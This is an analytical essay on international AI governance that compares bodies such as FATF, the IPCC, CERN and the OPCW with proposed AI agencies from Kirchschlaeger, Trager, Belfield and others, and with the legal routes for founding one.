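In a review, officials from other countries read a country's laws and visit it for about two weeks. They rate separately whether the laws exist and whether they work. FATF's full membership then discusses the report. A country with serious weaknesses usually gets about a year to improve. If it does not, FATF can put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring and publish what it needs to fix. FATF asks other governments to take protective measures against countries on the "black list", where Iran and North Korea have been for years.

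Grey-listing carries no legal penalty. Its force comes from foreign banks, which may ask more questions, charge more or drop customers from the country.

#### What listing does

Researchers disagree about how much a listing affects a country's financial flows. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund, in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), estimated that capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP on average. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer international bank transfers but sent no fewer. Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro, in *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (2017), found no general effect on flows of bank money.

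The results of these studies differ partly because they measure different kinds of money. Countries also tend to be listed when they are already in trouble, so investors may have had other reasons to leave. A listing probably does hurt, but an AI agency should not count on an effect of 7.6% of GDP.

Governments act as though listing matters. Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than unlisted countries. Pakistan, on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, completed all 34 items in its two action plans.

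Changing what happens in practice is harder than changing laws. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reported in 2022 that 76% of assessed countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but only 9% were effective at preventing criminals from hiding behind companies. Similarly, if an AI agency graded countries on their laws, every country could end up requiring tests while very few were carried out.

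#### Which AI rules it suits

The FATF model suits rules for companies that rent out computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that cloud providers could check their customers' identity as banks do, and that peer review could align these rules across countries without a treaty. It also notes that this plan would miss developers with their own data centres, because they do not go through an intermediary.

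Much of frontier AI falls into that gap, and also into a political one. FATF has never grey-listed the United States, although its 2016 review gave the country the lowest possible rating for openness about who owns companies. Listing works best on countries that need foreign banks more than those banks need them. An AI list would put pressure on a small country that hosts smuggled chips, but probably not on the United States or China.

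### The Financial Stability Board: naming the largest firms

The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis, to coordinate the regulation of banks and markets. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU. Its charter says it creates no legal rights or obligations, but members agree to peer reviews and to outside assessments of their financial systems.

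The FSB checked about sixty jurisdictions and in 2011 listed Libya and Venezuela as uncooperative. Libya was at war that year, so the case is weak evidence of how a listing affects a country's cost of finance.

Its list of banks is a more interesting model for AI. Each year the FSB names about thirty banks whose failure could damage the world economy, and their home regulators make them hold more capital. From 2022, most of these banks also had to fund themselves with shares and certain bonds worth at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets, so that investors would bear losses before taxpayers did. The FSB reported that all the banks subject to this rule had met it.

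The standard did not determine what governments would do in a crisis. Credit Suisse was on the list when it collapsed in March 2023. The Swiss government had a plan for winding it up but instead arranged a sale to UBS and guaranteed up to 9 billion francs against losses.

A similar board for AI could name the developers whose models pose the greatest risk and agree what extra security and testing their home governments should demand. This would need no treaty, and the board could update the list every year as the leading companies change. But bank regulators already had the power to make banks hold capital and to inspect their accounts, while few governments can yet make a developer delay a model.

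### The IPCC: agreement at the cost of speed

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses the authors for their expertise and to balance regions, sexes and experience. The physical science report of 2021 had 234 authors, who assessed more than 14,000 publications.

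Authors write a first draft for other experts to review and a second for both experts and governments. Reviewers submitted about 78,000 comments on the 2021 report. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects, and the authors check that each change is accurate. For the 2021 report, this line-by-line session took two weeks.

Governments have no duty to act on IPCC reports, but they approve the summaries, so they find it hard to dispute the science in negotiations. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and more than 150 states signed the UN climate treaty in Rio two years later. The procedure does not catch every mistake. The 2007 report included a claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, based on a source without proper scientific review, and the panel did not withdraw it until January 2010.

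The main difficulty in using the IPCC as a model for AI is how long its reports take. Governments asked for a special report on 1.5°C of warming in December 2015 and received it in October 2018, 34 months later, which was quick by the IPCC's standards. At the doubling rate that the UN's Scientific Panel estimates, the tasks AI agents can handle would become between 30 and 360 times longer in 34 months, so a report on their abilities would be out of date before delegates approved it.

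The World Internet Conference recommends the IPCC as a blueprint because it has helped governments to agree despite great uncertainty. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence also cited it as a precedent, but wanted a yearly report, quarterly digests and special reports on new risks. The UN body's approach seems better. An AI body can copy the IPCC's broad selection of authors and its open review, and let scientists publish urgent findings without government approval. If governments want a text they cannot later disown, they can negotiate a few pages on slower-moving questions, such as what counts as a dangerous ability.

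### CERN: sharing what nobody can sell

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 because none of them could afford a large particle accelerator alone. It now has 25 members, which keep paying for it because their physicists need the machines. Together they contribute roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. The founding convention excludes military work and requires CERN to publish its results.

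CERN's greatest success, the discovery of the Higgs boson announced in 2012, relied on data from the Large Hadron Collider, which was also its worst budgeting failure. In 2001 CERN admitted that the collider would cost about 850 million Swiss francs more than planned, and the machine started in 2008, three years late.

Many people who propose a "CERN for AI" want countries to pool money and chips, as CERN's members pool money for physics research. But a frontier model, unlike the Higgs boson, can be sold. It is worth billions and can help to run an army, so members would want to know who may use it, who earns the profits and who can keep a copy. Commercial interests undermined joint research at Euratom, which six countries set up in 1958 to develop nuclear reactors together. Its members preferred to support their own industries, and by the late 1960s they could not agree on a research programme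 for several years ahead.

CERN's yearly contributions equal about 0.3% of what private investors put into AI infrastructure in 2025, so a laboratory with CERN's budget could not keep up with the leading companies.

The laboratory could still do useful safety research. Better ways to test a model, contain an agent or detect tampering with a chip would help every country, and companies would lose little by sharing them. But the laboratory would need access to frontier models, which only the companies can provide. Nabil suggests that a group of like-minded, technologically advanced countries could run such a centre more effectively than the UN, or that companies and research institutions could do so with government funding. A small group could protect secrets more easily, but countries outside it might suspect it of building weapons.

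### The OPCW: inspecting private industry

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the closest precedent for inspecting AI companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons completely, but thousands of ordinary factories make or use chemicals that could be used in them. The treaty has 193 parties, including the United States, China and Russia.

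#### Routine inspections and trade secrets

Governments declare chemical factories, and the OPCW chooses which to inspect. Before the pandemic it carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year. Inspectors usually give two to five days' notice, depending on the chemicals. They compare each plant with its declaration and may take samples.

Companies worried about espionage, so negotiators built in several protections:

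- Managers can cover equipment or papers that have nothing to do with the inspection, as long as they find another way to answer the inspectors' questions.
- Inspectors are bound by secrecy, and the OPCW has a commission for disputes over leaks.
- Instruments can run in a "blinded" mode that reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty and hides everything else in the sample.

The blinded instrument is the best idea here for AI. Inspectors could run a fixed set of tests on a developer's own machines and see only whether the model had passed, without reading its code or taking a copy. But there is no agreed list of dangerous AI abilities, as there is for dangerous chemicals.

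Industry helped make the system workable. Governments held trial inspections at real plants during the negotiations, and the American chemical industry lobbied for ratification. The industry had a commercial motive because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. An AI treaty could give companies a similar motive by restricting the sale of advanced chips to non-members. There are also far fewer frontier developers than chemical plants, so inspectors could visit each developer much more often.

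#### Challenge inspections

Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not, and the inspected country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 states can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

No country has used this power to demand an inspection. A country that does so may have to reveal its intelligence, will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and can expect the other country to demand one in return. After a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the poison but did not demand an inspection in Russia. The United States weakened the principle further in 1998 with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

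An AI agency should therefore not rely on one government to accuse another. It would do better to let its own staff start short-notice inspections, or to pick some sites at random so that a visit implies no suspicion.

#### The stockpiles, and Syria

Inspectors verified the destruction of every chemical weapon that members had declared, a total of 72,304 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. Eliminating these stockpiles may be the greatest success of any disarmament treaty. Chemical weapons are easier to control than AI in one respect, because an inspector can watch a shell being destroyed and know that it is gone.

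**Syria** joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation shipped them out within a year. But the government had not declared everything. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out further chemical attacks, including one in Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people.

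In November 2017 Russia protected its ally Syria by vetoing the renewal of the UN-backed team that identified those responsible for chemical attacks. The OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation identify the attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step forced the government to reveal its remaining weapons. A full search became possible only under the new government that followed the rebels' overthrow of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The OPCW then said there were more than a hundred suspected sites.

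The 2018 vote is still a useful precedent. If the members of an AI agency can widen its mandate by majority vote, they can get around a Security Council veto to investigate and name a violator, though not necessarily to punish one.

### Matching each function to a model

| Function | Best model | What to copy | A poor substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | IPCC | Broad choice of authors and open review | OPCW: scientists will not share doubts with a body that can accuse them |
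| Align national rules | ICAO | Common standards and audits of regulators | CERN: a laboratory has no influence over ministries |
| Keep technical limits current | IMO | Amendments that take effect unless enough states object | IPCC: line-by-line approval is far too slow |
| Press weak regulators to improve | FATF | Peer review and public lists | IAEA: inspectors can report a weak law but have no market to close |
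| Set extra duties for the largest developers | FSB | A yearly list of companies | ICAO: audits of governments do not single out risky firms |
| Inspect companies | OPCW | Short-notice visits and blinded tests | FATF: reviewers read laws and interview officials, and would miss a hidden training run |
| Track chips | IAEA | Accounts, seals and cameras | FSB: it relies on what national regulators already know |
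| Do joint safety research | CERN | Shared funding and open results | WAICO: training and trade links do not produce test methods |

The worst mistake would probably be to use CERN as a model for control, because CERN never had to stop anyone from building a rival collider. A joint AI laboratory would replace companies and end the race between them, as its supporters sometimes hope, only if governments also banned private frontier training and used inspectors to verify the ban. Otherwise, the laboratory would be one more competitor.

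Using ICAO's methods to enforce a ban would fail less visibly. An average score of 69% is tolerable in aviation because a weak regulator mostly endangers its own airlines' passengers. But a ban meant to prevent even one catastrophic training run could fail because of one country with a weak regulator. FATF's lists have the same limit, since they reduce bad practice without eliminating it.

None of these bodies is a good model for emergency warnings, for which the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents is a better guide. No model shows how to enforce a limit on the United States or China against its will. ICAO and FATF depend on markets that these two countries dominate, and the IAEA and the OPCW refer the hardest cases to the Security Council, where both have a veto.

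## The proposals for an AI agency compared

Most concrete plans for an AI agency borrow from the bodies just described, usually from the IAEA. They differ mainly in whom the agency would oversee. Peter Kirchschlaeger wants a global regulator that deals directly with companies. Robert Trager and colleagues want an agency that judges countries and leaves each government to regulate its own companies. Some authors would stop the most advanced AI training, and others would start with an office that has no authority over countries or companies.

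### Two early proposals

Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, proposed an international AI organisation in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The organisation would start as a forum where governments discussed policy and take on a larger regulatory role as support grew. They left its eventual powers open. Few governments had any AI policy at the time.

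Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, gave his agency more to do. In *We, the Robots?* (2021), he imagined a body modelled on the IAEA that would help countries use AI peacefully and enforce a few "red lines" through their governments, including a ban on systems that people cannot control or contain. He later took part in the work of the UN's Advisory Body, which named the prospect of such systems as a possible reason for a stronger institution.

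### Kirchschlaeger's International Data-Based Systems Agency

Kirchschlaeger, a professor of theological ethics at the University of Lucerne, has the most ambitious plan. He avoids the term "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "intelligence" is a myth that hides ethical problems. He prefers "data-based systems" because they collect and evaluate data and base their predictions and decisions on it. This choice of words has large consequences, because the term covers an online shop's recommendation software as well as frontier models.

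His plan has two parts. The first is a standard, "human rights-based data-based systems", under which everyone involved in a system must respect human rights at every stage. He told a session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum that these stages run from extracting raw materials to using the product, and that the standard includes deciding not to use some technologies (IGF's *Promoting Human Rights through an International Data Agency* (2023)). The second part is the International Data-Based Systems Agency (IDA), which would enforce the standard.

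#### What IDA could do

*An International Data-Based Systems Agency IDA* lists powers that no international organisation has over any industry. IDA could:

- permit or prohibit research and development projects
- decide whether a system may go on the market, as regulators do for medicines
- examine how developers design, produce and use systems, and demand reports and operating records
- send inspectors with "access at all times to all places and data"
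- call for the disconnection of a system, and fine the state or company responsible.

The best argument for these powers is the case of the woman who lost her housing benefit. IDA could have examined the system before any welfare office bought it, and could later have ordered it corrected in every country, which no national court can do.

The difficulty is the number of AI models. The online platform Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million. If each review took one specialist a week, and specialists worked 45 weeks a year, reviewing them all once would take 44,000 specialists a year, about 18 times the IAEA's entire staff. Nobody would submit most of those models for approval, and IDA could exempt low-risk systems, as the EU does, but somebody would have to write those exemptions because Kirchschlaeger's definition includes such systems.

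The fines also need more work. A state's fine would be a percentage of its annual budget. One per cent of the US federal budget is about $70 billion, 20 times the UN's regular budget, and it is hard to imagine any American government paying it. A company's fine would be a percentage of its pre-tax profit, so a developer that made a loss, as OpenAI did for years, would owe nothing. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by using turnover instead.

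Much of Kirchschlaeger's text on inspectors closely follows the IAEA's founding statute, including the phrase about access to all places and data. But the IAEA has those rights only where a state has asked for its help or accepted its safeguards, while Kirchschlaeger would apply them to states and companies in general.

#### Whether a resolution could create it

Kirchschlaeger wants the UN to found IDA through a resolution that draws up and adopts its statute. An ordinary General Assembly resolution could create a meeting place for governments and companies and let IDA ask them for reports. Such a resolution could not give IDA the right to enter a laboratory or fine a government, because the Assembly cannot delegate powers it lacks.

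The Assembly could instead adopt the statute as the text of a treaty and open it for signature, as it did with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. This is probably the most sensible way to carry out the plan. But IDA's powers would then come from ratification and cover only the countries that had ratified the treaty.

The Security Council can impose duties on every UN member without a treaty. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. To do the same for AI, it would have to treat the technology as a threat to peace, and the United States or China could veto the decision.

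Kirchschlaeger argues that IDA is realistic because every data-based system needs electricity and a connection, so somebody can always switch it off, and because it leaves traces that identify who is responsible. A service running in a known data centre can be switched off this way, but it is much harder to switch off a model that thousands of people have copied, and only the government of the country where a copy runs can cut the power. Traces also don't help until someone reads them, as OpenAI's delay in finding the Medicare breach showed.

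#### Who would run it

The General Assembly would elect IDA's director general, its board and the committees that enforce its rules. The United States and China would together have only two of the 193 votes. The IAEA's founders avoided this problem by reserving seats on its board for the members with the most advanced nuclear technology.

IDA would also have a council with one representative each for states, business and civil society, but the council could only advise. New rules would normally go through the UN's treaty process, which a civil society group could start. In an emergency, IDA could make rules itself.

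None of IDA's eight organs is a court, so a company that IDA refused or a researcher whose project it banned would have no obvious place to appeal. This is a strange gap in an agency meant to protect human rights, which include a fair hearing and the freedom to do research. The statute's planned contents also don't include a budget.

Supporters at the 2023 session had different agencies in mind. Migle Laukyte, a legal scholar speaking from Barcelona, wanted a central place to collect the human rights assessments that the European Parliament was then proposing, so that companies could not simply take a harmful system to another continent. Frank Kirchner, a German robotics researcher, hoped for common design standards and somebody to monitor them. Hyeoung Joo Kim, from South Korea, warned that an agency controlling other people's use of data would itself need controls. Neither Laukyte's nor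 Kirchner's proposal would require the agency to approve products.

### What IDA's supporters actually asked for

Kirchschlaeger lists prominent people and groups as supporters of IDA or something like it. In their statements, most of them support international regulation but ask for less than IDA.

| Supporter | What they asked for | How it differs from IDA |
|---|---|---|
| The Elders, May 2023 | A treaty that founds an AI safety agency | The legal basis is a treaty, and there is no mention of market approval |
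| Guterres, June and July 2023 | An agency inspired by the IAEA; a month later, a UN body inspired by the IAEA, ICAO or the IPCC | He left the powers open |
| Türk, July 2023 | Urgent action, possibly including an international advisory body for high-risk technology | An advisory body could not ban anything |
| Pope Francis, message for 1 January 2024 | A binding treaty on developing and using AI | He did not ask for a new regulator |
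| Altman, May 2023 | An authority like the IAEA for superintelligence | It would leave most AI alone |

**The Elders**, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, came closest. They called for safeguards consistent with human rights treaties and for rich countries to share the benefits of AI, and they found that no existing agency had the mandate and expertise for this. Kirchschlaeger traces their two main suggestions to his own 2021 book. But they wanted a country to request, through the General Assembly, that the International Law Commission draft a treaty. The Commission, a UN body of legal experts, works slowly. In 1989 the Assembly asked it to consider an international criminal court, and the court's treaty took effect in 2002.

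**Guterres** said in June 2023 that only member states could create an agency. The three models he named in July cover most of the range of powers, from scientific reports to inspections. Kirchschlaeger considers two of them, ICAO and the IPCC, inferior to his own plan. Guterres has since focused on the bodies that states have created. In November 2026, according to Xinhua, he told the Security Council that countries should use the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier systems.

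Türk has moved closer to the idea of an agency since 2023, as his September 2026 call for independent verification shows. Pope Francis saw a large role for international organisations in reaching and enforcing AI agreements. His position is compatible with IDA, but also with giving the work to existing bodies.

**Altman** is the least convincing name on the list. He and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that an international authority should inspect and audit any project above a threshold of ability or computing power. They wanted to exempt developers below the threshold from licences and audits, and to let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. IDA would cover the systems they wanted to exempt, and its main subject, human rights, includes questions they wanted to leave to countries.

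### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues avoid direct regulation of companies in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an organisation that certifies countries, somewhat as ICAO audits aviation authorities and the Financial Action Task Force reviews banking rules. Two of the twelve authors worked for Microsoft, which sells AI in most of the world and would save money if countries had similar rules. The scheme would work like this:

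1. Members agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the job of enforcing them.
3. The organisation checks the law and the regulator's work, and certifies the country if both are good enough.
4. Members refuse to import goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips and other things that AI developers need.
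5. The organisation checks again later, and can withdraw the certificate.

Suppose there are three countries. Norland has the leading AI developers and the largest market. Meridia has no frontier developer, but makes a part that every advanced chip needs. Tarsia has cheap electricity and attracts developers by having no AI rules.

Norland and Meridia found the organisation, and both get certificates. When a Norland company then skips a required safety test, Norland's regulator has to deal with it, and the organisation does nothing to the company. If the regulator keeps ignoring such cases, Norland can lose its certificate, and all its AI companies then lose customers in Meridia.

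Tarsia stays out at first. It exports goods and services worth $40 billion a year, and Norland and Meridia buy 60% of them, or $24 billion. If a quarter of the exports to those two countries rely on AI from Tarsia, it stands to lose $6 billion a year in sales. A proper regulator would cost it $0.5 billion, and it would lose perhaps $2 billion from developers who came for the lack of rules. Tarsia therefore decides to join, because certification would cost it about $2.5 billion in total and save $6 billion in sales.

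If Norland never joined, the sales at risk would fall to $1 billion, because Meridia buys only 10% of Tarsia's exports, and Tarsia would do better without rules. The scheme would also require Meridia to refuse Norland's AI, which Meridia's banks and hospitals already use. Meridia could threaten to stop selling Norland its chip part, but Norland could retaliate with tariffs on everything else Meridia sells. Meridia would probably give up the scheme first.

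The scheme can therefore discipline a small country if the largest market takes part, but it gives the largest market little reason to join. The United States is in roughly Norland's position, and the Netherlands, home of the chipmaking equipment manufacturer ASML, is in Meridia's.

Customs officers can recognise an AI chip, but they cannot tell whether an engineer designed a car door with an uncertified model. A ban on all goods designed or made using AI would soon cover most trade, and World Trade Organization rules would require members to justify it. Trager's scheme would be more workable if members applied it only to AI services and chips. The scheme also excludes military AI, so a government could continue a dangerous project under its defence ministry.

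### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield, an academic at the University of Cambridge, narrows the trade penalty to chips. His paper, dated September 2024 and published online in July 2025, describes four institutions that could support one another:

- **National regulation** of frontier AI. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need permission both to train and to release a model.
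- An **International AI Agency** that harmonises these national systems and checks that they work.
- A **Secure Chips Agreement**, under which countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips.
- A **joint project** between the United States, its allies and companies, which would carry out frontier training itself.

Withholding chips also serves as the penalty inside each country, since a company that refused oversight could not build up the large stock it needs for frontier training. This penalty is easier to enforce than a fine on a foreign company, but it depends on frontier training continuing to need very large numbers of chips. Belfield expected the largest run of 2030 to need tens of millions. The modest training compute of Anthropic's 2026 models is a reason not to rely on that forecast, although developers also use chips for experiments and for serving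 customers.

Belfield proposed that the agency grow out of the network of AI safety institutes and the AI summits. The institutes would run the first tests, the summits would agree on safeguards, and inspectors would later visit data centres on a trial basis. The institutes have since developed joint tests much as he hoped, but the summits have moved away from safety and have not agreed on any safeguards that an agency could inspect.

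Belfield's fourth institution may also undermine his second. China would have to accept inspections from an agency whose leading members were running a rival frontier project and deciding who could buy chips. He puts agreements with adversaries in the project's final phase. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan over a similar sequence.

### Treaties to halt the most advanced training

Some authors think no agency could make the development of superintelligence safe at present, so they want an agency that prevents it. The most detailed such proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. The institute has argued for many years that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, which explains why its staff accept sacrifices that most governments would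 reject.

The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require developers to report those above 10^22. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to put them in monitored sites.

These limits are very low. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 320 chips could reach 10^24 operations in 90 days. Sixteen chips would need almost five years, which is why the proposal can exempt smaller owners. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could legally train a new frontier model.

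Better algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed limit, so the draft also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This restriction closes an important loophole, but it endangers human rights more than any other part of the draft. Governments would have to monitor what scientists study, and some would surely use that power against scientists they dislike.

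*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a twenty-year ban on superintelligence, enforced by an international commission. Miotti had earlier supported a plan for an international laboratory similar to CERN but with a monopoly on developing advanced AI.

An agency that enforced a halt would have a clearer job than IDA, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether software respects human dignity. But the countries with the most to lose would have to join first. The proposal for the agreement acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

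### OpenAI, Altman and the reply from Singapore

OpenAI's leaders have changed their position on outside control more than once since 2023. Altman told the US Senate in May 2025 that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he again said the world might need something like the IAEA.

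On 2 July 2026, Altman called in the *Financial Times* for a "simple framework" for advanced AI, built around a US-led forum of governments and independent technical experts. According to Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, the article did not mention the UN, although the UN's first Global Dialogue was to open four days later. In September, Altman was among the company heads who asked the UN to find a way to regulate the technology.

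OpenAI has an interest in which body is chosen, because it could influence a forum led by its home government more easily than one in which 193 states have a vote. But the United States is the only country that can directly regulate most of the leading developers, so an American-led forum could achieve things that the General Assembly cannot.

Chesterman wrote his reply with Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist. Both had been involved in the UN's Advisory Body, which did not recommend an agency in 2024, but they now call for a blueprint for one. They accept that Altman's forum would be better than leaving each country to improvise, but they object to companies and a few powerful states setting rules for everyone else.

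The agency Chesterman and Hall describe would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, and help governments build up their own regulators. It would not license every model. It could begin without a universal treaty, as a coalition of willing states, scientists and companies, and give the network of AI institutes a permanent home. They suggest that countries such as Britain, Singapore, India and Japan could start the work, so that the United States and China could not delay it.

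Governments could probably found this agency sooner than any other in this comparison, but it is much weaker than the one Chesterman imagined in 2021, which would have enforced red lines. If OpenAI or a Chinese developer declined to share a worrying test result, the coalition could respond only through its members' own laws. Those laws might be enough if the EU and India, with their large markets, both took part. Chesterman works in Singapore and Hall in Britain, and both countries would gain influence from a coalition of middle powers.

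### What the candidates for Secretary-General said

The next Secretary-General could revive the idea of an agency or let it drop. In September 2026, news outlets carried an AFP interview under headlines such as *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (AFP, 2026). Readers might assume that the candidate in the headline is Rafael Grossi, because he runs the IAEA.

The candidate was Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated. According to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian report of the interview, she said that AI would make a third world war even more dangerous and that the United States and China had to agree on the technology's future. She did not describe an agency.

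Grossi is much more sceptical. In July he told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was not a great supporter of what some people call AI governance (RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026)). He thought it almost impossible to keep track of what is happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could lump it all together and pretend to govern it.

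RIA's headline, that Grossi opposes global control of AI, slightly overstates what he said. He also wanted a practical approach with some common criteria, and said it was very important to work with the leading companies to get certain minimum guarantees. He compared this to the IAEA's work with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. His position leaves room for shared standards and perhaps some checks, but not for a body like IDA.

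The head of the IAEA knows better than most people what inspectors can do, so his doubts deserve attention. But when he spoke, he was also a candidate for UN Secretary-General. Argentina had nominated him in November 2025, according to the United Nations' *Interactive dialogue with Mr. Rafael Mariano Grossi*, and he needed to avoid a veto from the United States, which rejects global governance of AI. In a column for *The Economist*, he proposed that the UN reduce its functions and set priorities (La Nación's *Grossi expuso su visión de la ONU en una columna* (2026)), which fits poorly with founding a large new agency.

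Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026) reported that observers saw Grossi's plans for UN reform as favourable to President Trump and that analysts doubted China and Russia would support him.

### The World Internet Conference's framework

The World Internet Conference, based in Beijing, would give the UN the central role that Altman's article left out. Its framework, dated November 2025 and published more widely a year later, proposes a global platform for AI safety, mandated by the General Assembly and coordinated by the UN's digital technologies office. The platform would begin with discussion and standards, and states could later add binding duties through treaties.

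Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who had also worked on Trager's certification plan. Hall contributed to it, so views on a UN role do not split strictly between China and the West. Employees of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the AI developer MiniMax also contributed, and their companies would benefit if governments accepted the framework's criticism of export controls as "technological blockades".

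The framework is stricter on companies than its diplomatic language suggests, since they would have to disclose information about their systems and undergo safety audits. In an emergency, countries would act together to suspend risky experiments, halt the use of a model or freeze funds. The framework cites the World Health Organization's emergency committee as a precedent, but that committee only advises the organisation's head, whose recommendations do not bind governments. A body that could stop an experiment in another country would need far more power than that.

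Countries that broke their commitments would mainly damage their reputations. The organisation would assess them regularly and publish the results. A poor assessment might embarrass a small country that wants investment, but it would probably not bother the American government, which voted against the UN's scientific panel.

The proposal would also make duties depend on a country's level of development and technical capacity. That would spare poorer countries from rules written for frontier developers. China could also benefit by claiming the lighter duties of a developing country, so a treaty would have to base the duties on what a country's companies can build. China has since founded WAICO outside the UN, which makes it less certain that Beijing would give the central role to a UN platform.

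### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Aim | Legal basis and members | Power over companies | Sanctions | Human rights | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA | Protect rights and peace | UN resolution; states and others | Approve research and products; inspect | Fines, disconnection | The central standard | Appeals and budget |
| Trager and colleagues | Minimum rules for civilian AI | Agreement among willing states | None directly | Refusal of trade | Depends on the standards | Which goods count |
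| Belfield | Safe frontier AI with shared benefits | Grows from institutes and summits | Through national regulators | No advanced chips | Not the focus | China's reasons to join |
| Draft halt agreement | Prevent superintelligence | Treaty led by the US and China | Ban on large training runs, through governments | Pressure from members, including on chips | Restricts research | When to resume |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Reduce existential risk | Not specified | Inspect and audit above a threshold | Limits on deployment | Largely left to countries | Who founds and pays |
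| Chesterman and Hall | Evidence, standards, wider access | Coalition first, no universal treaty | None | None | Fairness and inclusion | Companies that refuse |
| World Internet Conference | UN-led coordination | General Assembly mandate, treaties later | Disclosure and audits | Bad assessments | Dignity and welfare | Who can order a halt |

Two of the plans, Kirchschlaeger's IDA and the World Internet Conference's platform, start from a General Assembly resolution but include powers that the Assembly cannot grant. The World Internet Conference deals with this by leaving binding duties for later treaties, and Kirchschlaeger could do the same. IDA would then begin as something close to the agency that Chesterman and Hall want, but with a stronger human rights mandate.

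Kirchschlaeger's aims might be easier to achieve through Trager's scheme than through a separate agency. Members could make certification conditional on a country requiring human rights assessments of risky systems and letting people contest automated decisions. National regulators would then check compliance, so no global office would have to approve millions of products. The woman who lost her benefit would get her documents from a local authority, and the company would face the same duty in every certified country. Governments that use AI for surveillance would resist such a condition, and some of them are large enough to keep it out of the standards.

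## Founding the agency: legal route, members, votes and money

Kirchschlaeger proposes founding IDA through a General Assembly resolution, which is one of several ways to found an agency. However, the only route that can give inspectors a right of entry is usually slow.

### Five routes

The least ambitious route is an AI office in the UN Secretariat. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence asked for a "light, agile" one close to the Secretary-General, and the UN opened its broader digital office about four months later. The Secretary-General can propose such an office, but the General Assembly has to pay for it. Budgets need a two-thirds majority, so just over a third of the members voting can block the funding. The office could keep the list of emergency contacts that would have helped Australia after the Medicare breach, but it could not give orders to a government or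 a company.

A subsidiary organ of the General Assembly is a little more secure, because a resolution sets out its mandate. States promised a scientific panel in September 2024, and it first met in March 2026. The United States could not stop it, since no state has a veto in the Assembly. But such an organ cannot bind anyone, so it suits research, training and voluntary reporting.

States could instead widen the mandate of an existing agency, which already has staff and members. If its founding treaty is broad enough, the members can do this by a vote, as the OPCW's members did when they let it identify the users of chemical weapons. Otherwise they have to amend the treaty. The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1957) requires two thirds of the members voting to approve an amendment, and two thirds of all members then to accept it through their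 own constitutional procedures. The IAEA has 180 members, so 61 governments can block a change by doing nothing. An amendment to enlarge its Board of Governors, approved in 1999, has still not taken effect. An amendment to let inspectors into data centres would probably be held up too.

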